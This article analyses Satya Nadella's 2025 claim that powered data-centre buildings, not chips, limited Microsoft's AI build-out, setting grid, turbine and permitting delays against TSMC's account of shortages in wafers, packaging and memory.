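# Satya Nadella's 2025 claim that power, not chips, limits the AI build-out

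## What Nadella said, and what it means for power to be the limit

In October 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that his company was short of powered buildings for its AI chips, not the chips themselves. He was speaking on BG2, a podcast hosted by the investor Brad Gerstner, alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Technology sites mostly reported the remark as saying that AI was running out of electricity, and eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) still cited it the next summer.

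AI models run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, most often graphics processing units (GPUs). Microsoft buys them, installs them in data centres, uses some for its own products and rents out the rest through its cloud business, Azure. For about two years the chips were the hard part to get, but by the end of 2024 that had changed, at least for Microsoft. *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips* (Confino, 2024) cites an estimate from the research firm Omdia that the company had bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, more than twice as many as any other customer. It also quotes Nadella from an earlier BG2 episode: "I am power [constrained], yes, I'm not chip-supply constrained." Nadella expected then to be in better shape going into 2026, but in October 2025, more than ten months later, he was making the same claim and the improvement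 had not arrived.

### The exchange on BG2

Gerstner recorded BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special* the day after Microsoft published its results on 29 October 2025. By his count, OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing, including $250 billion on Azure, and much of the conversation was about whether anyone would need that much. Gerstner noted that Microsoft and Google had both just said their cloud businesses would have grown faster with more GPUs. He then raised the opposite worry, a compute glut, meaning more installed AI computing than customers will pay to use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had told him that the chance of a glut in the next two to three years was "virtually non-existent". Gerstner assumed that both guests agreed.

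Huang had been a little more careful. In the 26 September interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Future of AI Computing* (2025), he called the chances of a glut "extremely low" until the world had converted all its general-purpose computing to accelerators, and agreed that the conversion would take "a few years". His company sells the chips, so he has an interest in that forecast. He also said that the world was short of computing but not of GPUs, since Nvidia would build whatever customers ordered.

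Nadella began his response to the forecast by saying that nobody can really predict the cycles of supply and demand in this market, and that the long-run trend matters more. He deferred on the trend to Altman, who had argued a few minutes earlier that demand for computing, like demand for energy, means nothing without a price. Altman said that if the cost of a unit of machine intelligence fell a hundredfold, usage would rise by much more than a hundredfold.

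In the sentence that made the news, Nadella said the biggest issue was "not a compute glut" but power, and "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". The published transcript is machine-made and prints "bills" for "builds", but Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* both have "builds", the only reading that makes sense. The statement describes two shortages, one of electricity and one of finished buildings near it. A region can have spare power while Microsoft has nowhere there to install chips because the building isn't ready.

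Without those builds, he said, "you may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory" and nowhere to plug them in. This could happen to any company in that position, but he then applied it to Microsoft by saying "that is my problem today". "That" could refer only to the slow building work, but the natural reading is that Microsoft had some chips waiting. He finished by saying that it was "not a supply issue of chips" and that "I don't have warm shells to plug into".

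A warm shell is a finished data-centre building with working power and cooling, ready for servers. The power can come through a grid connection, which is the utility's approval and equipment that let a site draw a given load from the public network. It can also come from on-site generators that bypass the network, which is called behind-the-meter power. A company's powered capacity is the electrical load, in megawatts or gigawatts, that its finished data centres can supply to equipment.

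Most press reports left out what Nadella said after his remark about warm shells. He added that it was hard to say which supply-chain constraints would emerge, because demand was hard to predict and he and Altman had not been good at projecting it. He also said that serving customers all over the world would bring its own constraints and that the path would not be a straight line. He came close to refusing to forecast. He did not say how many chips were idle or when the shortage would end, and he gave no test by which an outsider could tell whether it had ended.

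Altman disagreed with Huang and predicted that a glut would come "for sure", perhaps in two to three years, perhaps in five to six, and probably more than once. He blamed people's tendency to create bubbles and a supply chain so complex that "weird stuff gets built". A very cheap new source of energy could also leave buyers with large losses on contracts they had already signed. The cost of a given level of machine intelligence had been falling about fortyfold a year, a rate he found frightening for anyone building on the basis of today's prices. Altman's prediction doesn't contradict Nadella's claim, which was about the present.

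After Altman had left the episode, Gerstner asked whether Microsoft had been too conservative, since its finance chief, Amy Hood, had spoken of being short of power and infrastructure for many quarters. Nadella said Microsoft had sometimes turned demand away, including some from OpenAI, which might ask for a dedicated data centre of several gigawatts in one place. Such a site made sense for OpenAI but not for Azure, which needs capacity spread across regions and usable for many kinds of work. He also did not want to be installing one generation of Nvidia hardware just as the next reached full production. Some of the shortage therefore came from Microsoft's own choices about what to build and when, though Nadella still described the company as "supply-constrained".

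### From "warm shells" to "not enough electricity"

News coverage almost immediately focused on electricity rather than buildings. Tom's Hardware quoted Nadella's answer as far as the warm shells and explained what a shell is, but wrote in its headline that Microsoft didn't have "enough electricity to install all the AI GPUs in its inventory". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* did much the same, with "power shortage" in the headline and a lack of suitable data centres in the text. GMX's *Microsoft CEO says there isn’t enough power to fuel AI data centers* went further and reported that there was not enough power to keep Microsoft's AI data centres running. That is more alarming than what Nadella described, which was a lack of places to install new chips. Nothing he said suggested that working data centres were losing power. Wccftech reversed his meaning by writing that he had mentioned "a power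 glut".

Other reports extended Microsoft's shortage to other companies or to the AI industry as a whole. By 3 November, Telecomlive's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella on ‘new’ challeneges in AI* (2025) was describing electricity as the limiting factor in the whole race for advanced AI. PC Gamer's *If Microsoft can't source enough electricity to power all the AI GPUs* reasoned that if Microsoft lacked electricity, Amazon must too, and asked how Amazon would cope with its new $38 billion contract to supply OpenAI. In December, Linington's *The GPU war is over* (2025) called the power grid AI's new "ceiling" and presented the words "not chip supply constrained" as if they came from this episode, though they match what Nadella had said a year earlier.

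Nadella's statement in the autumn of 2025 was about Microsoft. The coverage added that power was limiting the whole industry and would remain scarcer than chips. Nadella is well placed to know Microsoft's situation, but he has an interest in how it is seen, since a chief executive would much rather tell investors that customers are waiting for capacity than that he has bought chips nobody wants. His word counts for much less on the industry, because he does not run Amazon's or Google's data centres. He had expressly declined to commit himself on whether power would remain the limit.

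### What a binding constraint is

To say that power is the limit is to say that it is the binding constraint, the input in shortest supply, so that only more of it would raise the amount of AI computing in use. In the simplest case,

chips in use = the smaller of (chips delivered, powered places for them)

Take an invented company that has received 100,000 accelerators and has powered places for 70,000.

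| What the company does | Chips delivered | Powered places | Chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Buys 20,000 more chips | 120,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| Finishes 20,000 more places instead | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Finishes 50,000 more places instead | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |

At the start, extra chips would only sit in the warehouse, while each new place lets the company use one more chip. In the last row, the company has built more places than it has chips, so 20,000 places stand empty and chips are the limit. A single large building can cause this switch, so what limits the company one autumn is weak evidence of what will limit it the next.

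Companies in the same industry can also face different limits. Suppose a second company has 50,000 chips and 80,000 powered places. Together the two companies have 150,000 chips and 150,000 places, so there is no overall shortage of either. Yet only 120,000 chips are running, because the first company lacks places and the second lacks chips. Their chief executives could therefore name different bottlenecks and both be right.

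Customers can be the limit too. If they will pay for only 60,000 chips' worth of computing, the first company has a glut, with 10,000 of its 70,000 installed chips lacking paid work and 30,000 more still in its warehouse. Nadella claimed that Microsoft's waiting chips had customers and lacked only a place to be plugged in. Counting the chips in the warehouse could not show whether he was right.

Some chips would be waiting even if power were plentiful, because engineers need time to install and test new hardware. The industry uses "dock-to-live time" to mean the time from a chip's delivery at a data centre to its first use by customers. If 5,000 chips arrive each week and each takes eight weeks to go live, about 40,000 are idle on any given day even when nothing is wrong. A stock of idle chips that keeps growing faster than deliveries, or chips that wait much longer than installation requires,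 would suggest a shortage of data-centre space with power, but Nadella didn't give figures for either.

### From gigawatts to chips

Companies announce data centres in megawatts and gigawatts and buy accelerators by the thousand. Comparing the two takes one division:

powered places = facility power ÷ all-in power per chip

The all-in figure adds to the chip's own power its share of the power used by the ordinary processors, networking, storage and cooling around it, and of the power lost on the way to the chip. In an example from August 2026, Nvidia started with 100 megawatts from the grid and subtracted 20 for facility overhead, 10 for losses in the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), and 10 for failures, restarts and pauses to save work. That left 60 megawatts for the AI work.

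For its current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which puts 72 Rubin GPUs in a rack, Nvidia gives a figure of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. That comes to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, everything included. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.5 kW = 400,000 chips

This is at the lower end of what Huang told BG2 in September 2025, when he put a gigawatt at 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs.

The number is also favourable because it assumes that the site uses an Nvidia package called MaxLPS ("Maximum Land Power Shell"). Designers have usually reserved enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. Racks seldom do this, so MaxLPS lets other racks use the spare power. Nvidia projects that this, with suitable site planning, fits up to 40 per cent more Rubin GPUs into the same supply. Without that gain, a gigawatt would hold about 286,000 chips at 3.5 kilowatts each. *DCBBS Blueprints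 for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, allows five megawatts for 1,152 of the same GPUs, or about 4.3 kilowatts each, which makes roughly 230,000 to the gigawatt.

So the same gigawatt can power anywhere from 230,000 to 400,000 of the same chip, depending on how much margin the designer leaves. Much of the difference comes from how much power and cooling the designer allows for each rack. Supermicro sizes its cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, whereas Nvidia, in tests with a model answering queries, cut its allowance from 136 kilowatts to 101 without losing throughput. Training models draws more power than answering queries, and Nvidia acknowledges that a site which starts with training may have to leave some rack positions empty at first. Still, if even part of the gain holds up in ordinary use, a company short of power can install more chips without adding power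 capacity.

Nadella gave no figure, but the same arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Each 100 megawatts of powered capacity that comes late leaves between 23,000 and 40,000 Rubin chips without power. Huang valued ten gigawatts at about $400 billion in September 2025, so at that rate the delay would leave about $4 billion of equipment idle.

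## The case that power and powered buildings are the limit

For the industry as a whole, the case rests on how long developers wait for chips and for power. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company xAI built a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in Memphis in four months. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, single out its strategy of bypassing the grid and generating electricity on site with truck-mounted turbines and engines. So a buyer in a hurry could get the chips, servers and a building within four months, while developers who rely on the grid usually wait years for power. If chips regularly arrive before the power does, power is the binding constraint. TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, has disputed the assumption that chips are readily available.

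### Where the years go

Utilities often postpone the dates they give data centres for connecting to the grid. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a common pattern in which a utility agrees to supply, say, 500 megawatts in 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers or high-voltage breakers any sooner. The utility often pays no penalty. Developers lengthen the queue by filing speculative requests with several utilities at once. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts, and 68 per cent of them had no land secured. Such totals overstate real demand, but real projects still have to wait behind the speculative ones.

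The grid also needs power stations to supply the new load. Gas turbines now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, and the transformers that raise a generator's output to transmission voltage now take just as long. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore allow at least four years for a new gas plant, up from about two. Argus Media reports turbine waits of up to seven or eight years. Solar farms and batteries are going up faster, but a grid operator can count on only a fraction of their output when demand peaks. Allowing for this, SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year for all customers.

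Transformers are scarce, and so is switchgear, the equipment that routes current and cuts it off in a fault. Power plants and data centres need both. *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), from the policy institute RAND, warns that weak supply chains for electrical equipment can delay grid projects, on-site plants and temporary generators.

Cooling increases both the power a site must secure and the work needed to build it. Pandey and colleagues describe a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment and 2.3 gigawatts of generators. Most of the difference allows for cooling, and the rest is spare generators. Liquid cooling also adds work for the building trades, which are already short of people. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate a shortage of 288,000 workers in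 2027. Electricians account for about 30 per cent of the hours on a site. Assembling the electrical and mechanical systems in a factory cuts on-site labour by about 63 per cent, so builders can ease the labour shortage faster than the turbine shortage.

Nadella named both electricity and buildings, and the delays fall roughly into those two groups. Late grid connections and missing turbines cause shortages of electricity, unfinished cooling systems and a lack of electricians cause shortages of finished buildings, and a missing transformer can cause either.

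### Who else has blamed power

Other executives had pointed to power before Nadella. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in May 2024 that power would be one of the biggest constraints on AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin*. Musk has predicted that the limit would move "from chips to voltage transformers to electricity generation", according to a secondhand quotation in *The real bottleneck*, by the blogger fullmetalresearcher. Both were forecasts, unlike Nadella's remark. In November 2025 Huang argued that China would win the AI race, partly because it builds power faster.

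Executives have reasons to exaggerate a bottleneck, so their companies' orders are better evidence than their statements. By September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter of that year. Microsoft had signed for more than five gigawatts since January. Even Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies, was installing 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus. Companies would be unlikely to take on the trouble of private power stations if utilities could serve them in time. Some have less choice than the figures suggest. *Growing the US electricity system*, from the University of Houston, reports that utilities increasingly require large cloud companies to bring their own power before connecting them.

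### What the United States can supply by 2030

RAND produced the best-known estimate of supply. Its researchers started with about 300 gigawatts of generation planned by 2030 and arrived at 82 gigawatts of net available capacity. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| | Planned capacity | Net available capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Connected to the grid | 151 GW | 33 GW |
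| Behind the meter | 149 GW | 49 GW |
| Total | 300 GW | 82 GW |

The planned figures are nameplate capacity, meaning what each plant could produce at full output. RAND reduced them to allow for projects that developers never finish and for plants that cannot run reliably when demand peaks, and it subtracted old plants due to close. On-site plants count because they relieve the grid at its busiest moments. Even a solar farm that opens on time adds much less than its nameplate capacity, so the fall from 300 to 82 doesn't mean that nearly three-quarters of the projects will fail.

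AI data centres will also have to share the 82 gigawatts with homes and factories. Most of the planned grid capacity is in Texas, while other regions could gain little or even lose capacity as old plants close. The estimate assumes that data centres never reduce their power use, even for an hour.

Fairly small changes in the assumptions change the 82-gigawatt estimate a lot. RAND (2025) calculated that raising the share of projects completed by one percentage point would add five gigawatts, and that delaying half of the planned closures would add 22. *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (RAND, 2026) estimates that reforms to permits, grid connections, transmission and backup generation could free another 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030. Even the low end of that range is larger than the original estimate, which is best read as a forecast that assumes the rules stay as they are.

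Whether any such figure is enough depends on demand. Sercy and Reed (2025) estimated both supply and demand in *The arithmetic of availability*, written for the Niskanen Center, a think tank. They took the projects waiting for grid connections, applied past completion rates and adjusted for performance at peak times, which gave 118 gigawatts of new supply by 2030. They estimated that peak demand, including a safety reserve, would grow by 103 to 197 gigawatts, so the country could have anything from a 15-gigawatt surplus to a 79-gigawatt shortfall. The whole range comes from the forecasts they used for data centres, which run from 33 to 109 gigawatts.

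Estimates of the grid's spare capacity differ. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* finds about 70 gigawatts of spare generating capacity when supply is tightest, against some 85 gigawatts of requests from data centres by 2030. SemiAnalysis excludes the reserves that grid operators require, finds almost no spare capacity and projects a national shortfall by 2027. PJM, the largest US regional grid operator, has already held its auction for power supply in 2027–28 and secured about 6.5 gigawatts less than its reliability target.

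Dependable power at a particular site by a particular date is scarce, but the country is not about to run out of electricity. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) modelled faster growth in data centres and found that little extra generation could arrive by 2030. In the model, existing gas and coal plants ran more to meet the demand, which they can do because they have plenty of spare capacity outside peak hours.

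### Paying to go faster

In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI published the main argument against treating power as a hard limit, *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* It accepts that power is difficult to get but expects the difficulty to add "months — but not years" to construction. It starts from the cost of power, which in the largest AI data centres is about $1 for every $10 spent on chips. If the price of electricity tripled, the combined cost would rise from $11 to $13, or 18 per cent. A company that has already bought the chips would usually pay that rather than leave them idle.

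The cost of a private power station leads to a similar answer. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant to power one gigawatt of off-grid computing equipment would cost about $5 billion. Epoch AI uses $30 billion as the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, while Huang's September 2025 figure works out at $40 billion. The plant therefore adds between an eighth and a sixth to the cost of the data centre.

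The extra revenue from opening early can pay for much of that. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so a 200-megawatt site that opens six months early takes in an extra $1 billion to $1.2 billion. In one of their examples, a site that size has 26 gas engines totaling 286 megawatts, which leaves spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. At their price of $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the engines cost roughly $490 million to $570 million, or about half the extra revenue. Fuel and staff also have to come out of that revenue, but the chips lose value even when idle.

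By September 2026 the gap between revenue and the cost of the plant had widened. Holbrook and colleagues estimated that a gigawatt used to sell access to AI models could bring in $100 billion a year, enough to cover the $5 billion plant in less than three weeks. The estimate applies to model developers, and only to computing that serves paying customers. A site earns nothing directly while it trains new models.

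Pandey and colleagues compared the equipment on offer at the end of 2025:

| On-site equipment | Cost per kW | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months' lead time; 2–4 weeks to install |
| Small industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months' lead time |
| Piston engines running on gas | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months' lead time; up to 10 months to install larger models |
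| Fuel cells running on gas | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |

Most of these are quicker than a utility's gas plant, which takes four years or more, but much slower than xAI's four months, which depended on rented machines. Customers have also accepted lower reliability to make private power cheaper. Several of Meta's own AI data centres have no backup generators and aim to run 99 per cent of the time, whereas conventional data centres aim for 99.999 per cent.

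Epoch AI also points to existing capacity that is idle for most of the year because utilities build for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. It cites an estimate that data centres could use 76 gigawatts of this spare capacity if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent, through partial reductions spread over about 85 hours. RAND's 82-gigawatt figure excludes this possibility. Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too optimistic and that nobody has tried this on anything like that scale.

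### Microsoft's plan for Pecos

In June 2026 Microsoft announced a data center campus of about two gigawatts near Pecos, West Texas, that will initially bypass the grid by using power from a gas plant next door. Chevron is to build the 2.67-gigawatt plant with the investment firm Engine No. 1 and sell the output to Microsoft for 20 years. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft to Build 2GW AI Data Center Campus in West Texas* (2026), Microsoft is paying for the generation and expects first power by 2028. Orrick, the law firm that advised Microsoft on the deal, says in *Microsoft Expands Global Data Center Capacity with 2 GW Data Center* (2026) that the plant will supply the campus independently of the public grid at launch and may be connected to it later.

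The schedule of two years from announcement to first power relies on equipment ordered much earlier. Argus Media reports that Engine No. 1 had secured about four gigawatts of turbines over the previous three years, along with transformers and breakers, before it teamed up with Chevron. The firm called this "critical" to meeting Microsoft's date. Microsoft avoided most of the wait for turbines by finding a partner that had already been through it, and later customers can't all do the same. The date is also uncertain. In April, Fortune (2026) had reported that the plant could start as early as late 2027. When Microsoft and Chevron announced the deal, construction had not begun, and Chevron planned to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, according to California Insider's *Chevron to fuel massive Microsoft West Texas data center with natural gas*.

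### What money has not hurried

Gas turbines are the clearest case of supply failing to rise with price. Manufacturers have expanded cautiously because they remember the early 2000s, when a boom in orders collapsed. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 output. Holbrook and colleagues found that by September 2026 the earliest free delivery slots were after 2030. One buyer paid 16 per cent above the original price, or 46 per cent with all costs included, to take over another customer's earlier slot, which got that buyer power sooner but did not add to the number of turbines being built.

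Piston-engine makers have responded better. Over the same year, the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres rose from 12 to 22. One of the biggest, INNIO, expects to raise its capacity from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about ten by 2030. Plants that use these engines need electricians, though not boilermakers, so they can compete for workers with the data centres they are meant to supply.

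Permit problems and local opposition are harder to solve with money, as Oracle has found with Project Jupiter, a planned campus in New Mexico with 2.45 gigawatts of its own generation. In November 2025 the developer applied for air permits for two gas plants, each designed to stay just below the federal pollution threshold for a longer review. The state received some 7,155 public comments and agreed to hold a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would cut nitrogen-oxide emissions by about 92 per cent. The state's Supreme Court still halted the new permit proceedings in August and, on 1 September, unanimously refused to let them resume even temporarily.

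The campus also lacked gas. Its pipeline was due to enter service on 15 August 2026, but the date passed before regulators had approved a route. The pipeline company now aims for February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. On their forecast, first gas would be eight or nine months late, which is still within Epoch AI's "months — but not years", provided the court lets the permits go ahead.

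## The case that chips are the limit

On 15 January 2026, eleven weeks after Nadella's remark, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave investors nearly the opposite account. TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia and most of its rivals design. A Citigroup analyst asked how the company allowed for the supply of electricity to data centres. According to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei replied that he had asked a cloud provider the same question. The provider told him that it had planned its power five or six years earlier, that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and that he should solve that before anything else.

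Later in the call, when asked how many gigawatts of data centres TSMC's output could fill, Wei himself said that the bottleneck was "TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption", and added "Not yet". (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory prints chips.) He thought the United States still had abundant power. TSMC had also looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no problem so far.

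The cloud provider's answer is second-hand, and both companies had motives to play down limits other than chips. A buyer that wants more chips has a reason to tell the manufacturer that nothing else is holding it back, because TSMC pays for the extra factories. TSMC was talking to investors who feared a bubble. The claim about planning five or six years earlier is also odd, because that was 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and few companies can have been planning then for AI on the scale of 2026. Some may have secured sites and grid connections that later proved useful, but the rush to order on-site generators suggests that many had not secured enough.

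TSMC stood to lose a great deal if Wei was wrong. It had spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real and had spent three or four months questioning customers and cloud providers and checking that they could pay. But the spending is weaker evidence about power in January 2026 than it looks. Wei expected it to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC was betting that there would be enough power in 2028 and 2029, which could be true even if power was short before then.

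### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

In January, Wei hoped that the gap between demand and supply would be narrow by 2028–29. He returned to the subject in April (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and July (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Two Chinese accounts cover the October call, 张's *台积电法说会* and 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

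| Call in 2026 | Forecast revenue growth for 2026 | Planned capital spending for 2026 | Wei on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Close to 30% | $52–56 billion | Very tight |
| 16 April | Above 30% | Near $56 billion | Wafers and packaging both very tight |
| 16 July | Slightly above 40% | $60–64 billion | "A very big gap" |
| 15 October | About 44% | $60–64 billion | Gap still large; no telling whether it will widen or narrow |

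So the gap did not visibly narrow, although TSMC's quarterly revenue rose 39 per cent, from $33.7 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Part of such growth comes from higher wafer prices. Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete, estimated in January that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20 per cent in each of the previous two years, partly because more of the wafers were advanced. Revenue grew by 35.9 per cent in 2025, so on his estimate the number of wafers grew by only about 13 per cent.

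TSMC publishes no figure for the gap between demand and supply. In July Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank told Wei that analysts were assuming demand for the most advanced chips was 30 to 50 per cent above what TSMC could supply. On that assumption, TSMC could meet between 67 and 77 per cent of demand. Sanders suspected that the true gap was much larger, and Wei said only that it was very big.

Wei doesn't take his customers' figures at face value either. He believes each of them tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. If three companies each plan to win the same market, together they will order more chips than that market can use. So some of the gap may be chips that nobody would have needed.

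He also became less confident about power. In early June he listed it among the bottlenecks, alongside chip capacity, equipment and suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). At about the same time he told reporters "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*), though in January he had said that TSMC already was the bottleneck.

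By July TSMC was checking the progress of data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure that its chips would not end up in inventory, the problem Nadella had described. In October Wei said that TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power at American sites, and that the cloud providers were well prepared. But ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), which summarises a story from The Register, cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026. TSMC gave no figures from its inspections, so its reassurance is hard to weigh against that report.

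### Wafers, packaging and memory

An accelerator needs a processor, memory to supply it with data and a package that joins the two. The scarcest of the three limits how many accelerators can be finished, just as the amount of data-center space with power limits how many can be used.

The processor is cut from a leading-edge wafer. TSMC names its manufacturing generations by nanometres, and in 2026 AI demand was straining 3-nanometre capacity in particular. A new factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. TSMC's 2026 output therefore depended heavily on decisions it had made by 2024, when its capital spending was only $29.8 billion. In the short run, it can get more wafers from existing fabs, convert 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work and close older lines to free space.

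TSMC does not normally add capacity for a generation of chips once it has reached its target, but in April it made an exception for 3-nanometre chips and announced three new fabs. The first, in Tainan, Taiwan, is due to start volume production in the first half of 2027, the Arizona fab later that year, and the Japanese fab in 2028. In October TSMC brought the Arizona date forward to the third quarter of 2027 and added another Tainan fab for the first half of 2028. It had nearly 20 fabs of all kinds under construction.

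Advanced packaging was also in short supply. TSMC's main method, called CoWoS, mounts processors and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. Accelerators are getting bigger, and the larger packages they need tend to warp. Test equipment was running short too, and a newer method meant to hold down costs was still on a pilot line. Wei said in July that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a competing method from Intel, because customers who could get their chips packaged elsewhere would buy more of TSMC's wafers. A supplier exaggerating demand would have little reason to send customers to a rival, so this is some of the best evidence that the shortage was real.

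High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. They can't expand quickly because they too need new factories and specialised equipment. HBM also competes for TSMC's wafers, because some stacks sit on a base chip that TSMC makes with its 3-nanometre process. When memory makers switch production to HBM, they have less capacity for the ordinary memory in phones and computers.

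Memory prices rose sharply in 2026. In January Wei expected this to nearly stop growth in unit sales of PCs and smartphones, and by April he was seeing a softer market for both. In July he said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent, when TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. With unchanged costs, a company would have to raise its prices about 3.6-fold to lift its margin from 50 to 86 per cent. AI companies get fewer accelerators for the same money when memory prices rise, and a late delivery of HBM holds up an accelerator even if its processor is ready.

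### Rationing

Memory makers let prices rise until some buyers dropped out, but Wei said TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. A supplier that holds its prices down during a shortage has to decide how much each customer gets. In July, TSMC was working with customers to divide its wafers between GPUs, other accelerators and ordinary processors (CPUs). AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, had increased demand for CPUs, which need the same advanced wafers. Wei had insisted in April that TSMC did not "play favorites". Cloud providers nevertheless asked it directly for capacity, though they are mostly its customers' customers.

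Elon Musk had predicted that electricity would become the limit, but in 2026 his companies Tesla and SpaceX started Terafab, a project to make their own chips. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reported that by October TSMC was considering working with Terafab. Wei's condition was that TSMC must run any factory they shared. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, cites supply-chain sources who took the October call as an open assertion of TSMC's bargaining power. TSMC would find it hard to gain such power if its customers already had all the chips they could plug in.

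Analysts who followed TSMC mostly treated chips as the main shortage. Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan said in April that TSMC's customers all called wafers their biggest constraint. Simpson dated the shortage for AI customers to 2024. If he is right, TSMC was short of capacity the whole time, including in the months when Nadella had chips waiting, so the limit didn't simply move from chips to power in 2025 and back in 2026.

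### What Nvidia's sales show

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure of a year earlier. Data centres supplied about 93 per cent of it, according to the news agency Xinhua, or nearly $108 billion. At Huang's September 2025 rate of $40 billion per gigawatt, those sales would equip about 2.7 gigawatts of data centres a quarter, or close to 11 gigawatts a year.

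The conversion is rough, because any price increases since then would mean fewer gigawatts, and Nvidia sells worldwide, so not all of them would be in the United States. Even so, 11 gigawatts a year is a lot compared with the 15 that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add for all its electricity customers. Sales on this scale could support the case for a power shortage as easily as the case for a chip shortage.

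Nvidia's revenue counts a chip as sold whether it goes straight into a rack or waits six months in a warehouse. It leaves out chips that customers wanted but could not get, so it can't measure a shortage. It does show that chip supply was growing fast. The doubling in sales also makes it less likely that buyers in general were stuck for a year with large and growing piles of chips they couldn't power, since some of them should then have cut their orders. A few buyers could still have been in that position, and others may have ordered early for buildings they expected to open later.

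### How Nadella and Wei can both be right

Nadella was talking about chips that one company had already received, whereas Wei was talking about the chips that all of TSMC's customers wanted next. TSMC plans capacity with its customers two to three years ahead. A cloud company could have received every accelerator it had ordered for the autumn of 2025, lacked finished buildings with power to run them, and still have asked TSMC for more chips for 2027 than TSMC could make. Huang's claim that the world was not short of GPUs is also consistent with this, if he was assuming that customers ordered early enough.

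Companies can also face different limits at the same time. A company whose buildings are late could sell its waiting chips to one with spare powered space. It may well prefer not to, because the sale would help a competitor and it would have to wait for new chips once its own building was ready. A general shortage therefore gives companies a reason to keep chips they can't yet use, so idle stock at one firm is poor evidence that the industry has enough.

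A shortage of power can make the shortage of chips worse. A data centre that can't get more electricity can still do more computing if its owner replaces old accelerators with more efficient ones. Those need the newest wafers. TSMC says its next generation, A14, will use 25 to 30 per cent less power than its 2-nanometre chips at the same speed. The same supply could run 33 to 43 per cent more of them, counting only the power the chips draw. Wei gave low power consumption as one of the main reasons customers keep moving to new generations.

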